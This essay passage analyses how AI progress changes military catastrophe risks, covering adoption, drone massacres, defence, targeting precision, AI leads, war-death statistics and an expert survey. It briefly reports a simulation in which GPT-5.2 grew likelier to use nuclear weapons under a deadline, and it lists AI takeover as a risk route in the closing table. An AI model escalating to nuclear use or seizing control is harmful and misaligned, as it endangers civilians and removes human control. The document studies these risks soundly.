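Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, has argued that how fast an armed force adopts a technology depends on how much it has to reorganise as well as on what it can afford. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful applications, and both from people's adoption of them. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan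 and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, however fast its methods improve.

Their essay is often cited as a reason to doubt sudden dangers, but it explicitly excludes military AI. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, explains why the usual checks on adoption are weaker there. A hospital that adopts a faulty system may have to pay damages, whereas taxpayers, soldiers and civilians bear most of the losses from a faulty weapon. Secrecy hides many of the mistakes. The Pentagon's AI strategy also requires officials to review the funding of exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI, which penalises units that are slow to adopt it.

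Both views fit part of the evidence. Software that helps people plan and choose targets has spread quickly. According to an American official cited by Steckler, staff could process fewer than 100 targets a day before they had image-recognition software, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 after the military added Claude. Autonomous drones have spread much more slowly, as Replicator shows. Even software updates can be delayed. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, the captain of an American warship put off installing one because it was unclear how the AI would behave in combat.

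The targeting figures also show that when processing targets gets faster, something else can limit the number of strikes. American forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day. If staff could process 5,000 a day, then strikes must have been limited by aircraft, munitions, approvals or a shortage of worthwhile targets. Another tenfold gain in processing speed might have made little difference to the number of strikes.

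Slow adoption therefore protects against some routes to catastrophe more than others. It helps least against nuclear escalation, because the concern there is AI that advises leaders and analyses intelligence, which is the kind armed forces are adopting fastest. It may also help less against a massacre than against a conventional victory. An army has to make autonomous drones work alongside its own troops, aircraft and radio signals, but a small unit that only wanted to kill civilians could skip much of that work.

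A large war would weaken these obstacles further, at the time when states had most reason to use the weapons. Steckler expects that a total war with an equal opponent would overcome most of the cultural, bureaucratic and political obstacles, though not the shortage of parts and factories. Ukraine used to take one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, and can now do it in as little as two weeks.

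### What AI research and robots could change

If AI did the research and robots did the factory work, physical limits and slow adoption might matter less. Pruet and colleagues quote very different expectations about how AI will affect research. Microsoft's chief executive wants to compress the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that AI could slow science, because researchers could keep wrong theories for longer if AI makes good predictions from them.

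AI already produces original results in mathematics and software, where a computer can often check the answer. A better battery or a new factory also requires physical work. Suppose a new drone takes a year to develop, with six months of design and programming and six months of testing and preparing a factory. If AI made the design and programming ten times faster, the project would still take 6.6 months. To make the whole project ten times faster, AI would have to speed up the testing and factory preparation just as much.

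Some evidence from 2026 suggests that drone programmes can already move quickly when the design is simple. SpektreWorks, an American company that may have only 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for an attack drone based on the Iranian Shahed. American forces were flying it in combat less than a year later. But Steckler says it is unclear whether the company could mass-produce the drone, which is the harder problem for anyone planning a massacre.

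Robots could make drones cheaper to assemble. One Ukrainian manufacturer pays its average worker $500 a month, while a comparable American worker earns more than $5,000. Robots that could assemble drones would remove much of this difference, so they would probably help rich countries more than Ukraine or Russia. The drones would still need batteries, magnets and chips, so the savings would be limited unless robots also made those parts more cheaply. The rocket companies' accounts that Pimpale used suggest that automating all the research and office work would cut costs two- to threefold. If the same were true of drones and their delivery, an attacker could kill two to three times as many people with the same budget. A tenfold reduction in costs would require much more automation of physical work, and Ukraine's record so far doesn't show how soon that might happen.

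Research by AI would do less to speed up adoption. Former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig told Pruet and colleagues that the military impact of AI depends less on the technology than on how well armed forces absorb it. AI can write training manuals and connect incompatible software, but commanders still have to decide how far to trust it. Autonomy would at least reduce the need for pilots, one of the largest burdens on a force that wants to use huge numbers of drones.

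### Weapons that need no new technology

Choussat thinks ethics and competing military priorities hold back mass-killing drones more than engineering does. He expects ordinary drone development and mass production to make large swarms widely available in five, ten or fifteen years.

This makes the threat more serious but less dependent on frontier AI. If Choussat is right, the danger would grow as factories made drones cheaper, even if governments stopped all work on more capable general models. Maas and colleagues similarly argued that existing military AI could have large effects on war even if progress slowed or stopped.

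The danger is still connected to AI progress, because better AI makes autonomous drones more useful to ordinary armies. An army has little use for a drone that can't tell friendly troops from enemy ones. Once drones can do that, more governments will have a reason to order them by the million, and any government that does will own a stockpile it could turn on civilians. AI progress may therefore increase the danger mainly by giving governments a legitimate reason to build the drones a massacre would require.

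Experience since 2020 partly supports this. That year, Aguirre's critic observed that nobody seemed to be publicly developing the drones in the "Slaughterbots" film. By 2026 both sides in Ukraine were experimenting with drones that chose their own targets, but they did so to get around jamming, and no government had announced a weapon for massacring civilians.

### Whether defence gains as much

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI also helps defenders, and that restricting it could leave defenders worse off than attackers who ignore the restrictions. Their best example is computer security, where the owners of a program can use AI to find and fix flaws before an attacker finds them. Google has done this with open-source software.

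The example applies well to cyberweapons and to the computers that support nuclear forces, if the owners make repairs promptly. It applies less well to drones, because a software company can send a repair to millions of computers, but a city has to buy interceptors, install them and keep people ready to use them. Better AI might make each interceptor more effective without increasing the number around the city.

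Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives some reason for optimism, because the defender can eventually benefit as both sides' forces grow. In Ukraine, defenders have gained and lost the advantage as each side introduced new drones. AI will probably speed up this contest, but nobody can infer from that who will be ahead at any given time. A government can improve its odds by investing in defence early, and that decision depends little on how capable AI is.

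### Whether precision reduces deaths

More accurate weapons sometimes do less damage. As missiles became more accurate during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy the same targets with smaller warheads, and they had much less need for their largest weapons. Better AI might similarly let an army attack one vehicle instead of a whole street.

Sullivan cites military research which found that mistaken identity was involved in about half of the incidents in which American forces harmed civilians between 2007 and 2012. Perfect recognition might have prevented up to half of those incidents, if commanders had trusted it. It would not have prevented those in which commanders knew that civilians were nearby and attacked anyway.

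Precision can also increase the total number of deaths by making more attacks possible. According to Sullivan, AI helped the Israeli army go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day, which is 730 times as many if it continued all year. If the army attacked every target, the total harm to civilians would rise unless the average harm per strike fell to 1/730 of its earlier level or less. The law requires an army to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage separately for each strike, so an army can obey this rule every time and still kill many more civilians overall.

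Aguirre's critic roughly estimated that automation would save about 650,000 lives over 30 years if it prevented a quarter of the deaths in conflicts involving states. Those conflicts were killing about 87,000 people a year when the critic wrote in 2020. The estimate is slightly above the lower end of Aguirre's range for the expected deaths from a 10 per cent rise in the chance of nuclear war (500,000), but far below the upper end (150 million). The lives saved by automation could outweigh the added nuclear risk only if the risk of nuclear war is very small or AI raises it by much less than 10 per cent.

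### Whether better AI is harder to predict

AI weapons can be unpredictable because they are incompetent. Steckler cites American marines who got past an AI security camera by hiding in cardboard boxes or disguising themselves as trees. Better AI should make that kind of failure rarer, which goes against Aguirre's claim.

However, fixing one failure sometimes creates another. Steckler describes how developers trained self-driving cars on crash data, and the cars then swerved so aggressively that they caused more crashes. Payne found a different problem in simulated crises, where GPT-5.2 became much more likely to use nuclear weapons when it faced a deadline. A model that is more capable on average can still do something its owners never tested for.

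Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations will catch most such problems because they test systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. That is plausible in business, but in May 2025 the Pentagon ordered that its weapons-testing office lose nearly 74 per cent of its staff and 80 per cent of its budget. An article in War on the Rocks questions whether the Pentagon can evaluate AI systems before it deploys them.

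Aguirre's claim therefore seems most likely to hold for weapons that fight other autonomous weapons, because the enemy can exploit predictable behaviour, and less likely to hold for a drone that flies to a fixed place. In both cases, the number of dangerous surprises depends heavily on testing, which governments can expand or cut regardless of how AI progresses.

### The level of AI and the lead in AI

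Some dangers grow when everyone's AI improves, even if no country is ahead. Cheap autonomous drones become available to more governments and eventually to armed groups, and rival forces operate faster systems near each other.

The success of a disarming nuclear strike depends mostly on the attacker having better AI than its rival. Better sensors make more of the rival's missile launchers vulnerable, but the attacker may gain nothing if the rival's decoys improve equally. A missile shield also depends on a lead, because a rival with equally good AI can build cheaper missiles and decoys. A coup depends on a lead within one country, because the plotters need better AI, or more obedient machines, than the officials and soldiers who might stop them.

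Whether the greater danger comes from a lead in AI or from wide access to it depends partly on how much computing power the most dangerous capabilities require. Pruet and colleagues suggest that if these capabilities require far more than anyone has used so far, only the United States and perhaps China could develop them, and other countries might become militarily irrelevant. If they require little, small groups could acquire them.

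The danger also depends on how quickly AI improves. Pruet and colleagues describe a scenario in which one country is permanently behind in AI and has to decide whether to attack its rival's AI programme. If AI brings gradual benefits, the weaker country has little reason to attack, because it would lose more from a war than from waiting. But if a small lead could suddenly become decisive, attacking early looks more attractive, so a war could start before the leader has built any new weapons.

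Any lead may be small and short-lived. In 2018 Horowitz compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, and suggested that its commercial development might spread military uses so fast that the first country to adopt them would gain little. An article from the Modern War Institute argues that the American advantage in computing is less decisive than it looks. In December 2025 the White House allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, when 18 of the world's 20 largest clusters of AI chips mainly used chips of that generation. China also has more than twice the electricity-generating capacity of the United States.

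A country that leads in AI research doesn't necessarily lead on the battlefield. If its AI is six months ahead of a rival's, but its armed forces take two years longer to use it, the country is in practice 18 months behind. In an interview with Rodriguez, Scharre described the contest between the United States and China as a competition over adoption, and said that AI accounts for about 1 per cent of the American defence budget. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (2026), published by the US Army War College, argues that the Pentagon's procurement can't keep up with how quickly China and Russia adapt.

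A policy can reduce one kind of danger while increasing the other. Controls on chip exports may slow the spread of capable AI to governments that would misuse it, but if they work, they also widen the American lead over China. Sharing technology would narrow that lead but put the same capabilities in more hands.

### What the history of war deaths can tell us

Deadlier weapons don't always make wars deadlier. After 1945, the world's nuclear arsenals grew from a handful of bombs to roughly 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. Yet no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in any of them.

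Researchers disagree about whether this means war has become less dangerous. A study summarised by PoliSciData used revised figures for battle deaths between 1900 and 2002 and found that the risk of dying in battle fell substantially after the Second World War and again after the Cold War. According to the study, earlier research missed this decline because its data on different kinds of conflict were not comparable.

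The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a more pessimistic conclusion in the 2019 book *Only the Dead*. According to *Trends in International Warfare*, a summary of the research, extremely lethal wars are no less likely now than they were in the 1930s. Braumoeller told the Mershon Center at Ohio State University that the escalation process that led to the world wars is still there and that "nothing has changed". In this view, the long period without a world war could easily be luck.

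A simple calculation supports the point about luck. Suppose world wars start at random, at the twentieth century's average rate of two per century. The chance of going 81 years without one, as the world has since 1945, is about 20 per cent. At one per century, it is 44 per cent. Aaron Clauset, who studied wars between states since 1823, calculated in 2018 that the peace among great powers would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it was clearly different from chance.

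The two findings can both be true. The average person's risk of dying in battle can fall while the chance of an enormous war stays the same, because rare wars account for so many of the deaths. Figures on battle deaths often fail to account for larger populations and smaller armies, according to a review of Braumoeller's book in Law & Liberty. They also leave out most civilians, who would be the main victims of a drone massacre.

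The record is therefore a poor basis for predicting whether AI weapons will make wars deadlier. Nuclear weapons may have prevented some wars while making the worst possible one much worse. AI weapons could have a similar effect if governments fear them, but might not if leaders see them as cheap and easy to control. Braumoeller also found that the state of international order strongly affects how often conflicts begin, so relations between the great powers may matter more than the quality of their AI weapons.

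### What a survey of experts found

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to assess 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts answered in late 2025 and looked ahead to late 2030.

On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from "weapons and cyberattacks" at 21 per cent if governments and companies carried on as usual, and at 12 per cent if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. More experts named this among their top three worries (26.8 per cent) than any other risk.

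These numbers are weaker evidence about AI weapons than they appear. The category combines autonomous weapons with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so there is no separate figure for drones. An event counts as a catastrophe if it causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A single hurricane can cause losses that large, and a cyberattack that did so would qualify even if it killed nobody.

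The experts also gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, even with precautions. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies. They mention that forecasting tournaments with much stricter thresholds, 800 million deaths in one case, produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. The survey is good evidence that many specialists worry about weapons and cyberattacks and think precautions would help. The researchers didn't ask whether the danger from AI weapons rises with each advance in AI.

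### How AI progress affects each route

The last column of the table rates the evidence that AI progress changes the danger, which is separate from the evidence that the danger exists.

| Route | Input AI moves | Limiting factor | Direction of change | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone massacre by a state | Need for pilots, guidance, production cost | Factories, delivery, people out of reach, defences | Up, with a jump when pilots become unnecessary | Moderate for guidance, weak for the rest |
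| Drone attack by terrorists | Software and expertise | Obtaining thousands of drones unnoticed | Up from a low level | Weak |
| Disarming nuclear strike | Sensors, data analysis, cost of interceptors | Need for near-total success, rivals' countermeasures | Up with a large lead, unclear if rivals advance together | Weak |
| War that starts or spreads through automation | Speed, quality of warning and advice | Leaders' choices, independent checks | Probably up, by an unknown amount | Weak, mostly from simulations |
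| Lasting tyranny | Surveillance, forces that can't refuse orders | Divided control, foreign rivals, skilled workers | Up | Moderate for surveillance, weak for permanence |
| Extinction through AI takeover | AI capability, robots that replace workers | Reaching everyone, machines' dependence on people | Up, especially if robots can run an economy | Very weak |
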